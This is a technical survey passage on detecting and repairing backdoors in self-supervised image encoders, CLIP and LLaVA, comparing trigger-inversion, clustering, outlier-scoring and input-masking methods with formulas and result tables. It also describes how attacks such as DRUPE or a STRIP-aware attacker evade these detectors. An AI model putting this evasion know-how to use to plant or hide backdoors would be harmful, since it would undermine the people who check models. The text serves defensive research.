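SSL-Cleanse, by Zheng and colleagues, adapts the label-by-label search of Neural Cleanse by using clusters in place of the missing labels. It groups unlabelled images by their embeddings and treats each group as a possible target.

The program first has to decide how many groups there are. It tries several numbers and calculates a silhouette score for each, which measures how well the images fit their groups. For one image, let $d_{own}$ be the average distance to other images in its group and $d_{near}$ the average distance to images in the nearest other group. The score is:

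$$s = \frac{d_{near} - d_{own}}{\max(d_{near},\, d_{own})}$$

If the distances are 8 and 2, the score is 0.75, which indicates a good fit. The program averages the scores over all images, plots the average against the number of groups, and picks the number of groups at which the curve bends most sharply.

The detector's accuracy depends heavily on this step. On ImageNet-100, which has 100 classes, the standard way of finding the bend gave only 20 groups, and the detector was right about half the time, no better than guessing. When Zheng and colleagues smoothed the curve by averaging neighbouring scores, the estimate rose to 100 groups and the accuracy to 80%. They already knew that this dataset had 100 classes, so it is unclear how well the smoothing would work when the number of classes is unknown.

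For each group, SSL-Cleanse searches for patterns that make images from other groups resemble it. If $x_i$ is an image in the group and $x'_j$ is a stamped image from outside it, the search minimises:

$$-\cos\big(f(x_i),\, f(x'_j)\big) + \lambda \cdot \mathrm{size}$$

The constant λ sets how heavily size counts. SSL-Cleanse runs the search twice for every group, once measuring size as the area the pattern covers, which suits patches, and once as the pattern's total strength, which suits faint triggers that cover the whole image. The detector reports a backdoor if any group's pattern is an outlier on either measure, with an anomaly index above 2.

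Zheng and colleagues tested SSL-Cleanse on 600 clean and 600 backdoored encoders, trained with three self-supervised methods on two datasets.

| Attack | Backdoored encoders caught | Clean encoders flagged | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| SSL-Backdoor (patch) | 207 of 300 | 36 of 300 | 78.5% |
| CTRL (spread) | 243 of 300 | 38 of 300 | 84.2% |

SSL-Cleanse had an overall accuracy of 81.3%. It missed a quarter of the backdoored encoders and flagged about one in eight clean ones. Its accuracy was much lower than DECREE's 98.9%, but the attacks were harder to detect. Both attacks used poisoned data, and some of the resulting backdoors worked on only about a third of triggered images. SSL-Cleanse did better on the spread trigger than on the patch, which suggests that measuring a pattern's strength helps detect triggers that an area-based search would miss.

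It also needs more data than DECREE. In the main experiments, it used unlabelled images equal to 10% of the training set. In a test against CTRL on CIFAR10, cutting this to 5% lowered its accuracy from 80% to 71%.

SSL-Cleanse can also repair an encoder by making it unlearn the trigger. It makes two altered copies of a clean image and, half the time, adds a recovered pattern to one of them. It then trains the encoder to give that copy the same embedding that the original encoder gives the other, so the encoder learns to ignore the pattern as it learned to ignore cropping. The repair reduced attack success rates from between 32% and 82% to below 2%, and clean accuracy fell by about one percentage point on average. The repair needs a recovered pattern, so it cannot help when the detector misses a backdoored encoder.

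### CLIP-Inspector: fixing the size and comparing the effect

CLIP-Inspector, which Jindal and colleagues presented in April 2026, searches directly for faint triggers, but they designed it for a slightly different problem. A company may pay a provider to adapt CLIP to its task by prompt tuning, which leaves both of CLIP's encoders unchanged and trains a small extra network to adjust the class captions for each image. A dishonest provider can put a backdoor in that network. The trigger barely moves the image's embedding, but it causes the small network to adjust the captions so that the target becomes the best match. DECREE can't detect this backdoor because it examines only the image encoder.

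CLIP-Inspector does have labels to go through, namely a list of candidate classes. For each class c, it searches for one pattern δ that pushes unrelated images towards that class. It needs about 1,000 unlabelled images, which can come from an outside source. If $l_c$ is the similarity between an image and the caption for class c, the search solves:

$$\max_{\delta}\; \frac{1}{|D|} \sum_{x \in D} \Big[\, l_c(x + \delta) - \max_{c' \neq c} l_{c'}(x + \delta) \Big] \quad \text{subject to} \quad |\delta| \le \frac{4}{255} \text{ at every pixel}$$

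D is the set of images, and the expression in brackets is the gap between the score of class c and the highest score of any other class. The pattern may cover the whole image, but the constraint keeps it invisible by letting no brightness value change by more than 4 on a scale of 0 to 255.

Neural Cleanse requires every pattern to work and compares their sizes, whereas CLIP-Inspector applies the same visibility limit to every pattern and compares how often each one works. On a backdoored model for Caltech101, a collection of object photographs, CLIP-Inspector's pattern for the target class worked on 94.7% of images, and its best pattern for any other class worked on 28.5%. For the same target, Neural Cleanse found patterns that worked about 99% of the time in both the clean and the backdoored model, so only the patterns' sizes could reveal the backdoor.

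To decide whether a model has a backdoor, CLIP-Inspector combines each class's success rate with how easily the search made progress, then checks whether one class stands out from the rest. Jindal and colleagues tested it on ten datasets, with one clean model and four backdoored ones for each. It classified 47 of the 50 models correctly, or 94%. Since 40 of the 50 had a backdoor, a detector that flagged every model would have scored 80%.

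AUC is a better measure here because it does not depend on the proportion of backdoored models. CLIP-Inspector's AUC was 0.973, compared with 0.495 for Neural Cleanse and 0.687 for Pixel Backdoor, another scanner, which searches for triggers that change few pixels. CLIP-Inspector wrongly flagged one of the ten clean models, but ten is too few to estimate its false positive rate precisely.

All three mistakes involved tasks on which the models did poorly: classifying aircraft types, textures and satellite images. If a model already confuses its classes, a pattern that pushes images towards one of them stands out less. Jindal and colleagues argue that nobody would bother to put a backdoor in such a weak model. That may be true, but it doesn't help a user who gets a false alarm about a weak model.

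Jindal and colleagues also tested an attacker who makes the model react only to the exact trigger, as BadVision does. This lowered the average attack success rate from 99% to 64%, and CLIP-Inspector reportedly still caught 8 of the 10 models. One of the two misses had a high anomaly score, but they did not count it as a detection because the recovered pattern worked less than half the time. They did count the textures model, where the pattern worked only 32% of the time, so applying the same rule to both would reduce the count to 7.

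The recovered patterns can also be used to repair the model. Jindal and colleagues added them to images, kept the correct labels, and trained the model a little further. The average attack success rate fell from 84.4% to 6.1%, with no loss of clean accuracy. Further training on clean images alone lowered the rate only to 64.6%, and adding random patterns lowered it to 52.7%, so most of the improvement came from imitating the trigger well. Unlike detection, this repair requires labelled images.

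There is much less evidence that CLIP-Inspector works on encoders. Jindal and colleagues put backdoors in three CLIP image encoders, using random noise, a triangle and written text as triggers, and the unmodified method flagged all three. An adapted version also detected the dormant CLIP backdoors that Jin and colleagues built.

Another limitation is that its list of 50 candidate classes always included the real target in the main experiments. That is reasonable for a finished classifier, whose classes the owner knows, but someone inspecting a general-purpose encoder would have to guess which classes an attacker might have chosen. DECREE was designed to avoid this problem.

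### Patterns that nobody planted

Every method based on trigger inversion can raise a false alarm when a clean model has a weakness that resembles a backdoor. Jindal and colleagues note that searches for small triggers sometimes settle on adversarial noise, a pattern that fools a model even though nobody trained the model to respond to it. DECREE's size cutoff and the comparisons between classes or clusters are ways to distinguish these weaknesses from real backdoors.

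CLIP's text encoder can have its own backdoor, with a word or phrase as the trigger. DECREE does not cover this case because its search relies on gradual adjustments, which work for pixels but can't turn one word into another. *Assimilation Matters* (Wang, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) introduces a scanner called AMDET, which instead adjusts the vector that represents a word inside the encoder. It looks for a vector that makes the representations of all the words in a caption unusually alike, as real triggers did in the backdoored text encoders.

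Wang and colleagues found vectors with this effect in OpenAI's official CLIP, although nobody had planted a backdoor in it. To distinguish these natural features from deliberate backdoors, AMDET also checks how the search's loss changes around the vector it has found. In tests on 3,600 clean and backdoored models, it had an F1 score of 89.9%, a measure that combines the share of backdoored models a detector catches with the share of its alarms that are correct.

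## Can triggered images be found by where their embeddings lie?

A backdoor moves the embeddings of triggered images towards a target, so they often form a tight group or lie apart from those of clean images. Several detectors flag images whose embeddings show signs of this. Most of these detectors do not need to reconstruct the trigger, so it matters little whether the trigger is a patch or covers the whole image. But they need triggered images to examine, which a defender will find only in a poisoned training set or among incoming images.

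### Plain clustering

Activation Clustering, a 2018 method for ordinary classifiers, takes all the training images with one label and splits their embeddings into two groups using k-means, a standard clustering algorithm. If an attacker has labelled triggered cats as airplanes, the images labelled "airplane" should divide into real airplanes and triggered cats. *The "Beatrix" Resurrections* (Ma, Wang and colleagues, 2022) reports that the method identified the infected classes of traffic-sign classifiers with an F1 score of 92.5% when every triggered image carried the same trigger.

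This method relies heavily on labels, because grouping images by label gives k-means images that are alike apart from the trigger. An encoder's training data has no labels, so k-means has to split the whole collection at once, and it may separate cats from trucks instead of triggered images from clean ones.

K-means picks the split with the smallest total squared distance between the points and the centres of their groups. Suppose that, along one dimension, 50 cat images lie at 0, 50 truck images at 10 and a single triggered image at 40. Splitting off the triggered image gives a total of 2,500, while splitting off the cats gives about 882. K-means therefore groups the triggered image with the trucks, even though it is 30 units from the trucks and the trucks are only 10 from the cats.

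In *ASSET*, Pan, Zeng and colleagues (2023) tried Activation Clustering on SimCLR encoders trained without labels on poisoned CIFAR10 images. It caught 36.8% of CTRL's triggered images and wrongly flagged 21.3% of the clean ones. On two attacks with patch triggers it did worse than guessing, catching less than 10% of the triggered images while flagging about 28% of the clean ones. Those two attacks rarely worked, so there was less to detect, but CTRL succeeded 81.4% of the time.

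This seems to contradict Hou and colleagues, who judged from their plots that any clustering algorithm could separate CTRL's images. Triggered images made up only 1% of the data in Pan and colleagues' test, which may explain the difference. Clustering is probably enough when the triggered images are numerous and well separated, or when the other images have already been sorted by label.

### Comparing an image with its neighbours

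*Detecting Backdoor Samples in Contrastive Language Image Pretraining* describes a way to find triggered images when they are very rare. The developer trains CLIP on the untrusted data as usual, then draws random batches of 2,048 image-caption pairs and measures the distance from each image's embedding to the 16th-nearest image or caption embedding in its batch. A large distance suggests that the image may contain a trigger.

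If triggered images sit close together, this distance should be small. But a batch rarely contains many of them. At a poison rate of 0.01%, a triggered image in a batch of 1,024 has about a 90% chance (0.9999^1023) of being the only one. Its nearest neighbours are then clean images some distance away.

A refinement called SLOF, the simplified local outlier factor, also checks how isolated those neighbours are:

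$$\mathrm{SLOF}_k(q) = \frac{1}{k} \sum_{o \in N_k(q)} \frac{d_k(q)}{d_k(o)}$$

Here $d_k(q)$ is the distance from image q to its kth-nearest neighbour, and $N_k(q)$ is the set of its k nearest neighbours. If this distance is 0.6 for an image and 0.2 for each of its neighbours, the image's score is 3. An image in an evenly populated region scores about 1. Another variant, DAO, raises each ratio to a power that depends on how many dimensions the data fill around that neighbour. With a power of 2, the score of 3 becomes 9.

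The method needs the full training set and a model trained on it, but not labels, a clean set of images or any knowledge of the trigger. The main tests used 2.3 million captioned images from the web and two types of image encoder, ResNet-50 and a vision transformer (ViT). The table gives the AUC for five of the attacks.

| Attack | ResNet-50, distance | ResNet-50, SLOF | ViT, distance | ViT, SLOF |
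|---|---|---|---|---|
| Patch | 0.998 | 0.999 | 0.985 | 0.964 |
| Photo filter | 0.995 | 0.996 | 0.991 | 0.977 |
| Faint picture blended in | 0.998 | 0.999 | 0.997 | 0.884 |
| Three triggers, several targets | 0.985 | 0.987 | 0.783 | 0.862 |
| Patch, captions unchanged | 0.968 | 0.971 | 0.692 | 0.715 |

With ResNet-50, the method detected spread triggers as well as patches, and SLOF was only slightly better than plain distance. With ViT, the results were worse, and SLOF was often weaker than plain distance. The lowest scores came from an attack that adds the trigger only to images whose captions already mention the target. That backdoor worked 19% of the time on ViT, so missing it is less serious than the scores suggest, but the blended-picture trigger worked 95.8% of the time and still lowered SLOF's AUC to 0.884.

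A developer can avoid the problem by using ResNet-50 for detection and then training any kind of encoder on the filtered data, but someone screening a ViT that has already been trained can't do this. Chen and colleagues varied the type of encoder, among other things, in their 2026 tests of the Platonic Defense.

False alarms do little harm in this setting because the developer can simply delete every flagged image. To catch 95% of the images with the patch, SLOF on ResNet-50 wrongly flagged 0.25% of the clean ones. In a set of 2.3 million, that is about 5,750 clean images for roughly 220 triggered ones. When the experimenters deleted the 10% of images with the highest DAO scores and trained again, the patch's success rate fell from 100% to 0% and clean accuracy from 17.0% to 16.2%. The photo filter still worked 9.6% of the time, and the attack with three triggers and several targets worked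 15% of the time.

Scoring the whole set took 15 minutes on four GPUs, but training the CLIP model used for scoring took about 100 GPU-hours. The filter therefore adds little compute only for someone who was going to train a model anyway.

The method also depends on triggered images being rare. At a poison rate of 10%, SLOF's AUC with 16 neighbours fell to 0.63, but using 256 neighbours restored it to almost 1. The proposed explanation is that, at this rate, a triggered image's nearest neighbours are other triggered images. But SLOF still scored 0.999 at 5%, where a batch of 2,048 contains about 100 triggered images, far more than 16. Either triggered images are less tightly packed than this explanation implies, or something else about the embeddings distinguishes them. Web-scale poisoning at such rates would be very expensive in any case.

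An attacker who controlled the training tried to lower the outlier scores but failed, and SLOF's AUC against the patch rose slightly, to 1. The experimenters tried only this form of evasion. They suggest that it failed because the neighbours change from batch to batch.

The detector was also run on the original web images, with no attack, and it found near-identical pictures of a birthday cake. They share a caption and appear 798 times, about 0.03% of the data. The experimenters recovered a pattern from these pictures that made their own CLIP model assign 92.4% of other images to the cake caption. On a published model trained on a larger collection, such a pattern worked 98.9% of the time. As a control, they searched for similar patterns for the great white shark, which worked 45.4% of the time on their own model and 13.1% on the published one. The comparison is a little unfair because the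 cake search started from a picture of the cake and the shark searches started from random noise. Still, it suggests that ordinary duplication on the web can produce something very like a backdoor.

PatchSearch, from 2023, also filters poisoned training sets, but for encoders trained on images alone. It sorts the images into clusters, cuts out the part of an image that most affects which cluster it falls into, and pastes that part onto other images. If many of them move to the same cluster, the pasted part probably contains a trigger, and the developer removes the images that contain it. The clusters only stand in for missing labels, so the method can work even if triggered images don't form their own cluster. It doesn't suit triggers that are spread across the image.

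### Unusual combinations of features

Ma and colleagues' detector, Beatrix, screens incoming images by checking which features occur together instead of measuring the distances between embeddings.

A layer of an image network produces a set of feature maps, each of which records how strongly one learned feature, such as a texture, appears at each position in the picture. If the rows of a matrix v hold these maps, Beatrix computes the Gram matrix:

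$$G = v v^{T}$$

To compute each entry of G, Beatrix multiplies two maps position by position and adds up the results. If both maps have the values (1, 3), the entry is 1 × 1 + 3 × 3 = 10. If the second map has the values (3, 1) instead, the entry is 1 × 3 + 3 × 1 = 6. Both features have the same average strength in the two cases, so a detector that compared averages would not distinguish them. Beatrix also repeats the calculation with the values raised to higher powers, which gives more weight to strong activations. Powers up to the fourth were enough.

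Beatrix next calculates a normal range for each entry in a class. It finds the entry's median over some clean images and the median distance from that value, then allows ten times that distance on either side. If the median is 50 and the median distance is 2, the normal range is 30 to 70. Values inside the range, such as 60, add nothing to the suspicion score. A value of 84 is 14 above the upper limit, so it adds 14/70, or 0.2. The final score is the average over all entries.

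Beatrix needs access to the network's internal features and about 30 clean images for each class, although 8 were enough to identify the infected class in one test. It still worked when 5 of the 30 supposedly clean images carried the trigger.

Ma and colleagues tested Beatrix on the published BadEncoder versions of Google's encoder and CLIP, using photographs of traffic signs. With the threshold set to flag 1% of clean images, it caught 99.8% of triggered images on Google's encoder and 100% on CLIP. However, BadEncoder's triggered embeddings are easy to separate from clean ones, as Hou and colleagues' plots show.

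A harder test used classifiers with a different trigger for every image. Activation Clustering's F1 score for finding the infected traffic-sign classes fell to 11.1%, while Beatrix scored 91.1%. The triggered images were mixed in with the clean ones in plots of the ordinary features but separate from them in plots of the Gram features.

These classifiers came with labels, which Beatrix uses to define what is normal for each class. When Pan and colleagues ran it on unlabelled data and treated all the images as one class, it caught 73.4% of CTRL's triggered images and flagged 2.8% of the clean ones. It caught less than 3% of the images from the two weak patch attacks.

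### ASSET: pushing the two groups apart

The methods above use an encoder's features unchanged. ASSET, by Pan and colleagues, trains a new network to behave differently on clean and triggered images. The defender supplies the suspect images and a small set of clean ones, which need no labels.

The new network gives k output values for each image, and the loss is their variance:

$$L(x) = \frac{1}{k} \sum_{i=1}^{k} \big(f_i(x) - \bar{f}(x)\big)^2$$

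Here $f_i(x)$ is the ith output for image x, and $\bar{f}(x)$ is the average of its outputs. Outputs of (2, 2, 2, 2) give a loss of 0, and outputs of (4, 0, 0, 0) give a loss of 3. If B is the clean set and D the suspect set, training aims at:

$$\min_{f}\; \frac{1}{|B|} \sum_{x \in B} L(x) \;-\; \frac{1}{|D|} \sum_{x \in D} L(x)$$

The program alternately lowers the loss on a batch of clean images and raises it on a batch of suspect ones. Most suspect images are also clean, so the two steps largely cancel out for them. Nothing in the clean set resembles the triggered images, so their loss rises and stays high.

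This simple version fails when triggered images are very rare, because they have little influence on the step that raises the loss. It also fails when the backdoor takes a long time to learn, because the network has to train for so long that it memorises which images belong to which set, and every suspect image ends up with a high loss.

Pan and colleagues therefore added an inner loop. A second, much smaller network receives features from the model trained on the suspect data and learns to output 0 for the clean set and 1 for the suspect set. Training again pushes the clean images in the suspect set toward both 0 and 1, so the images that score closest to 1 are mostly triggered. The program then raises the main network's loss only on those images.

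ASSET also has to choose a cutoff without knowing the poison rate. It sets aside the half of the images with the highest losses, fits a bell curve to the other half, and flags any image whose loss would be extremely unlikely under that curve. The procedure assumes that no more than half the images are triggered.

In Pan and colleagues' tests with SimCLR, ASSET caught 91.5% and 96.0% of the triggered images from the two patch attacks and 97.4% of CTRL's, while flagging less than 1% of the clean images each time. Removing the flagged images and retraining cut CTRL's success rate from 81.4% to 2.5%, although another table in the paper lists the starting rate as 61.4%. Detection rates stayed above 90% with three other self-supervised training methods. The defender had 1,000 clean images from the same collection as the training data, and many users could not obtain such images.

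Hou and colleagues later tested ASSET against five attacks, with the trigger on either half or 1% of the test images.

| Attack | AUC, half triggered | AUC, 1% triggered |
|---|---|---|
| BadEncoder | 0.978 | 0.901 |
| DRUPE | 0.858 | 0.858 |
| CTRL | 0.799 | 0.799 |
| BadCLIP | 0.773 | 0.943 |
| Early CLIP backdoor (patch) | 0.555 | 0.555 |

ASSET did well on BadEncoder, less well on DRUPE, whose triggered embeddings blend in with those of clean images, and hardly better than guessing on the early CLIP backdoor. It also did much worse on CTRL than in Pan and colleagues' own test.

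Three of the five numbers are the same to three decimal places in both columns, which is unlikely with such different mixtures of images and may be a copying error. Hou and colleagues also found ASSET's training unstable and reported its best round, so a defender who couldn't tell which round was best might do worse. ASSET flagged 84.9% of BadEncoder's triggered images, but the paper reports that the attack still succeeded 55.3% of the time with ASSET in use. If flagged images count as failed attacks, the success rate should have been at most 15.1%, so the two figures probably come from different settings.

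ASSET's failure on CLIP is due more to ASSET than to the attack. Pan and colleagues had excluded CLIP from their study because its training also uses text. Patch backdoors in CLIP are among the easiest for the neighbour-based method to detect, at least when the defender has the poisoned training set.

### When triggered embeddings blend in

Clustering depends on a gap between the groups, and SLOF depends on triggered images being more isolated than their neighbours. If triggered images are scattered among the clean ones, there is no gap and SLOF's ratio is close to 1. Beatrix can still work when the groups partly blend, because two groups of images can have the same average features but different combinations of them. But Ma and colleagues' paper predates DRUPE, so their success against BadEncoder is little evidence that Beatrix works on encoders designed to blend the two groups. *DSBA* lists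 ASSET and Beatrix among the defences that can exploit displaced embeddings, and describes an attack meant to remove the displacement.

A result from statistics, Le Cam's bound, sets a limit on what any such method can do. If half the images are triggered, the lowest possible error rate for a detector is:

$$\frac{1}{2}\big(1 - \mathrm{TV}\big)$$

The total variation distance (TV) between the embeddings of clean and triggered images is 0 when their distributions are identical and 1 when they don't overlap. If the TV were 0.2, even the best detector working from embeddings alone would misclassify 40% of the images in an equal mix of clean and triggered ones.

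Pan and colleagues draw an optimistic conclusion from the same bound. Clean and triggered images differ in their pixels, so for the images themselves TV is 1 and a perfect detector must exist. The argument gives no method for finding that detector, and it doesn't apply to embeddings, because an encoder can give two different images the same embedding. But it may help explain ASSET's result on DRUPE. ASSET's main network works on the images, and only the small inner network relies on features from the suspect model. Blending would then make the inner network less accurate without stopping the main one from detecting the trigger.

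### Does contrastive learning make backdoors harder to isolate?

In their 2023 paper on defending contrastive learning, Li and colleagues give a more general reason why triggered images may be hard to find. A classifier trained with labels tends to learn its normal task and the backdoor separately. It can learn the trigger as a shortcut to the label "airplane" without connecting it to what airplanes look like. In contrastive learning, they argue, the two tasks are entangled. The same process draws triggered images towards the target and airplanes towards each other, so the network learns both tasks together and their features mix. On this view, defences that look for a separate group of images, or for images that the network learns unusually fast, will often fail on contrastive encoders.

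Results from older defences fit this prediction. Anti-Backdoor Learning, which flags images whose loss falls early in training, caught between 6% and 20% of triggered images in Pan and colleagues' SimCLR tests. On CLIP with ResNet-50, its AUC ranged from 0.28 to 0.64. Entanglement may not be the only cause, because the contrastive loss for an image also depends on the other images in its batch, which adds noise to the scores.

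The neighbour-based method's results are harder to reconcile with the argument, since it separates triggered images almost perfectly on CLIP, which is also a contrastive model. The captions may explain this. Most attacks on CLIP replace an image's caption with one about the target, so the caption works much like a false label and the model can learn the trigger as a shortcut. When the attacker leaves the captions alone and uses images that already match the target, the trigger and the image's real content both indicate the target. The neighbour-based method had its lowest AUC on both types of encoder under these conditions. The AUC of another detector, Cognitive Distillation, dropped from 0.97 to 0.49 on ResNet-50 when the captions were unchanged.

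CTRL is a better test because it poisons images that have no captions. A purpose-built method can separate these images: ASSET detected 97.4% of them in Pan and colleagues' experiments. Beatrix caught most of them even without labels. Its results on BadEncoder aren't relevant here, since that attacker alters a finished encoder. Entanglement therefore seems to be a good reason to adapt classifier defences before reusing them, as Li and colleagues also conclude, but not a reason to think that triggered images can't be found.

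## Does disturbing an input reveal a trigger?

A user can also test a picture by altering it and watching how the encoder's output changes. A trigger that makes the encoder treat a cat as an airplane has to outweigh everything else in the picture. While the trigger works, covering the cat's ears barely changes the embedding, but covering enough of the trigger changes it a lot. The embedding of a clean cat photograph depends on many parts of the picture, so it usually shifts a little as each one is covered.

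Detectors that use this idea compare a picture with altered copies of itself, so they don't have to reconstruct the trigger or find other triggered pictures. Attacks like DRUPE, which hide triggered embeddings among clean ones, don't directly defeat these detectors, because the comparison doesn't use other pictures' embeddings.

### STRIP: blending in other pictures

*STRIP* (Gao, Xu and colleagues, 2019), an early detector of this kind, screens the inputs of ordinary classifiers. It blends each incoming picture with 100 clean pictures, one at a time, and runs the blends through the classifier. Blending a clean picture of a cat with one of a truck or a frog tends to make the prediction uncertain, but if the cat picture contains a strong trigger for "airplane", the classifier still labels the blend an airplane, whatever the other picture shows.

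STRIP measures this with entropy. If $y_{n,i}$ is the probability that the classifier gives to class i for the nth of N blends, the score is:

$$H = -\frac{1}{N} \sum_{n=1}^{N} \sum_{i} y_{n,i} \log_2 y_{n,i}$$

A blend adds 0 to the inner sum if the classifier puts all its probability on one label, 1 if it splits the probability evenly between two labels, and 3.32 if it splits it evenly among ten. STRIP flags pictures with a low score. The score measures how spread out the probabilities are for each blend, not whether the label changes from one blend to the next, so a picture would also score near 0 if the classifier gave every blend a different label with high confidence.

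To set the cutoff, the defender scores clean pictures, fits a normal distribution to the scores and chooses a small false positive rate. In one CIFAR10 test, clean pictures averaged 1.11 with a standard deviation of 0.31, so a false positive rate of 1% put the cutoff at 0.38. At that rate, STRIP caught every triggered picture in the main tests on CIFAR10 and traffic signs, and 98.15% of handwritten digits with a small square as the trigger. It also caught every picture with a faint cartoon overlaid on the whole image.

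Gao and colleagues concluded that STRIP was not effective against triggers that work only on certain classes. They built a CIFAR10 backdoor that worked on seven classes but rarely on ships or trucks, and STRIP's scores for clean and triggered pictures overlapped.

They also tested an attacker who knew about STRIP and trained the classifier to be as unsure about blends that contained the trigger as about clean ones. The attack still worked 99.95% of the time, and the scores no longer separated pictures with the trigger from clean pictures. But clean pictures now scored above 3.0, close to the maximum of 3.32, so a defender would notice that something was wrong with the model.

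STRIP needs class probabilities, so a user would first have to build a classifier on top of the encoder. They would also need clean pictures to blend with the inputs and to set the cutoff.

### Dropping and shuffling patches

PatchProcessing disturbs each picture by cutting it into a grid and either deleting some of the squares at random or shuffling them all, rather than by blending (Doan, Lao and colleagues, 2022, *Defending Backdoor Attacks on Vision Transformer via Patch Processing*). It repeats this several times and counts how often the classifier's label changes.

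PatchProcessing runs two tests on each picture and flags it if it fails either one. The first test deletes squares from the picture and looks for a patch trigger by checking whether the label changes too often. A triggered cat is labeled "airplane" at first, but the label returns to "cat" whenever the deleted squares include enough of the trigger. A clean cat usually keeps its label. The second test shuffles the picture and looks for a trigger spread across the whole image by checking whether the label changes too rarely. Shuffling makes a clean cat unrecognizable, but a spread trigger often survives, so the label remains "airplane". PatchProcessing sets the cutoffs using fewer than 1,000 clean pictures.

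The method suits vision transformers (ViTs), which process a picture as a set of patches and can relate any patch to any other. Convolutional networks such as ResNet build up their output from small neighbourhoods of pixels. On CIFAR10 and traffic signs, a ViT lost little accuracy even when almost half the picture was missing, while convolutional networks lost much more. Patch backdoors, however, were more fragile in the ViT. Doan and colleagues suggest that convolutional networks rely on smaller regions of the picture. As a result, deleting squares changes their labels for clean pictures more often, and for triggered pictures less often, than it changes a ViT's.

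The table compares a ViT with a ResNet-18, using a patch trigger and one that resembles a reflection across the whole picture.

| Trigger and dataset | ViT: triggered caught | ViT: clean flagged | ResNet-18: triggered caught | ResNet-18: clean flagged |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Patch, CIFAR10 | 90.1% | 0.5% | 88.8% | 10.7% |
| Patch, traffic signs | 94.9% | 1.2% | 93.8% | 10.0% |
| Patch, TinyImageNet | 95.8% | 35.3% | 99.0% | 43.5% |
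| Reflection, CIFAR10 | 90.0% | 16.8% | 48.9% | 10.7% |
| Reflection, traffic signs | 84.1% | 4.4% | 80.2% | 3.4% |
| Reflection, TinyImageNet | 90.9% | 12.3% | 12.0% | 4.0% |

The ViT's main advantage is fewer false alarms when the trigger is the patch, and a higher detection rate, especially on TinyImageNet, when it is the reflection. The ViT still had many false alarms with the patch on TinyImageNet, where missing squares reduced its clean accuracy more than on the other datasets.

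These were classifiers trained with labels, not self-supervised encoders. Huang and colleagues call PatchProcessing the encoder version of STRIP, but it counts label changes, so it also needs a classifier.

### BackdoorIDS: masking a picture step by step

BackdoorIDS, which Huang and colleagues published in March 2026, works on the embeddings themselves, so it needs no classifier. The detector masks more and more of the picture and checks whether the embedding drifts or jumps:

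1. Cut the picture into a 16 × 16 grid, which gives 256 patches.
2. Mask the patches one after another in random order, saving a copy of the picture at every stage. Only the first three quarters of the sequence count, because clean embeddings also move sharply once almost nothing is left.
3. Run every copy through the encoder.
4. Measure how far apart the first five embeddings are.
5. Cluster the whole sequence, using that measurement to decide how close two embeddings must be to belong together. Flag the picture if more than one cluster appears.

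The distance between two embeddings is 1 minus their cosine similarity:

$$d_{ij} = 1 - \cos(e_i, e_j)$$

The detector averages this distance over all pairs among the first k embeddings, where k is normally 5, and multiplies the average by a constant s to get the clustering radius r:

$$r = s \cdot \frac{1}{k(k-1)} \sum_{i=1}^{k} \sum_{j \neq i} d_{ij}$$

The clustering algorithm, DBSCAN, joins points that have enough neighbours within a fixed radius. A long chain of closely spaced points therefore forms one cluster, but a gap wider than the radius splits it.

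Here is an invented sequence of ten embeddings. Each is a direction in a plane, given as an angle.

| Stage | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 | 8 | 9 | 10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clean cat | 0° | 4° | 8° | 12° | 16° | 20° | 24° | 28° | 32° | 36° |
| Triggered cat | 0° | 1° | 2° | 3° | 4° | 60° | 61° | 62° | 63° | 64° |

For the clean cat, the first five embeddings are 0.0121 apart on average. With s = 5, the radius is 0.061, or about 20°. Each step is only 4°, so all the embeddings join into one cluster. The triggered cat's first five embeddings are 0.00076 apart, which gives a radius of 0.0038, or about 5°. The jump from 4° to 60° far exceeds that radius, so the sequence splits in two and the detector flags the picture.

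Huang and colleagues attribute the jump to a shift in the encoder's attention. In their examples, attention falls almost entirely on the trigger until masking disables it, then returns to the ordinary content. In two-dimensional plots, the embeddings of triggered pictures form a tight early group and a separate later one, while those of a clean picture follow a smoother path.

The early masks must not disable the trigger. Huang and colleagues estimate the chance of covering a trigger that fills a single patch at about 2%, but real triggers are often larger. BadEncoder's 10 × 10 square fills 25 patches of a 32 × 32 picture, so the four masks in the first five copies touch it about a third of the time. The method still works because a backdoor usually survives slight damage to its trigger. According to Huang and colleagues, a trigger stops working when masking affects almost half of it.

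### How well BackdoorIDS did

Huang and colleagues tested BackdoorIDS in five settings, with the trigger on 5% of the test pictures. They ran PatchProcessing on the same pictures.

| Attack and encoder | BackdoorIDS: triggered caught | BackdoorIDS: clean flagged | PatchProcessing: triggered caught | PatchProcessing: clean flagged |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BadEncoder, ResNet-18 | 95.78% | 17.38% | 84.32% | 22.73% |
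| DRUPE, ResNet-34 | 82.75% | 19.18% | 74.66% | 25.13% |
| BadCLIP, CLIP with ResNet-50 | 93.08% | 28.38% | 63.11% | 31.84% |
| BadCLIP, CLIP with ViT | 95.84% | 25.76% | 82.97% | 26.78% |
| BadVision, LLaVA-1.5 | 97.00% | 23.78% | 41.00% | 27.54% |

The BadCLIP in this table uses a visible patch and is not the invisible-trigger attack of the same name.

BackdoorIDS caught more triggered pictures than PatchProcessing in every setting and raised fewer false alarms. It also caught more than DeDe, a detector that rebuilds pictures from their embeddings. PatchProcessing again did better on a ViT than on a ResNet, while BackdoorIDS did well on both. However, BackdoorIDS flagged between a sixth and more than a quarter of clean pictures, a serious drawback for a service that receives mostly clean ones.

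There is less evidence on spread triggers than on patches. BadVision was the only attack tested that has a spread trigger; CTRL, which also has one, was not included. BadVision's 97% detection rate comes from 100 triggered pictures. BadVision may also be easier for BackdoorIDS to detect because it is selective about its trigger, and a backdoor that tolerates little damage to its trigger should switch off abruptly.

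DRUPE had the lowest detection rate, but many of the triggered pictures that BackdoorIDS missed were harmless. A detector that looks for the trigger's effect has little to find when the trigger doesn't work. The backdoor worked on 89.51% of the triggered pictures that BackdoorIDS caught, but on only 48.98% of the 109 that it missed. Huang and colleagues report that with the detector in use, the attack succeeded on 7.59% of the 632 triggered pictures, or 48. (The other figures imply about 53, a small discrepancy that doesn't change the result.) Gao and colleagues found something similar with STRIP. They examined ten triggered pictures that it missed, and six no longer produced the target label.

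The random order of the masks had little effect on the detection rate on BadEncoder, which ranged from 94.70% to 96.24% over ten orders. Other settings had more effect. An 8 × 8 grid cut the false positive rate on the BadCLIP ViT from 25.76% to 6.67%, but it also lowered detection from 95.84% to 86.4%. Measuring more than five embeddings at the start, or enlarging the clustering radius, also reduced false alarms and lowered detection somewhat. The rates in the table therefore reflect one possible compromise, and the method can reach lower false positive rates.

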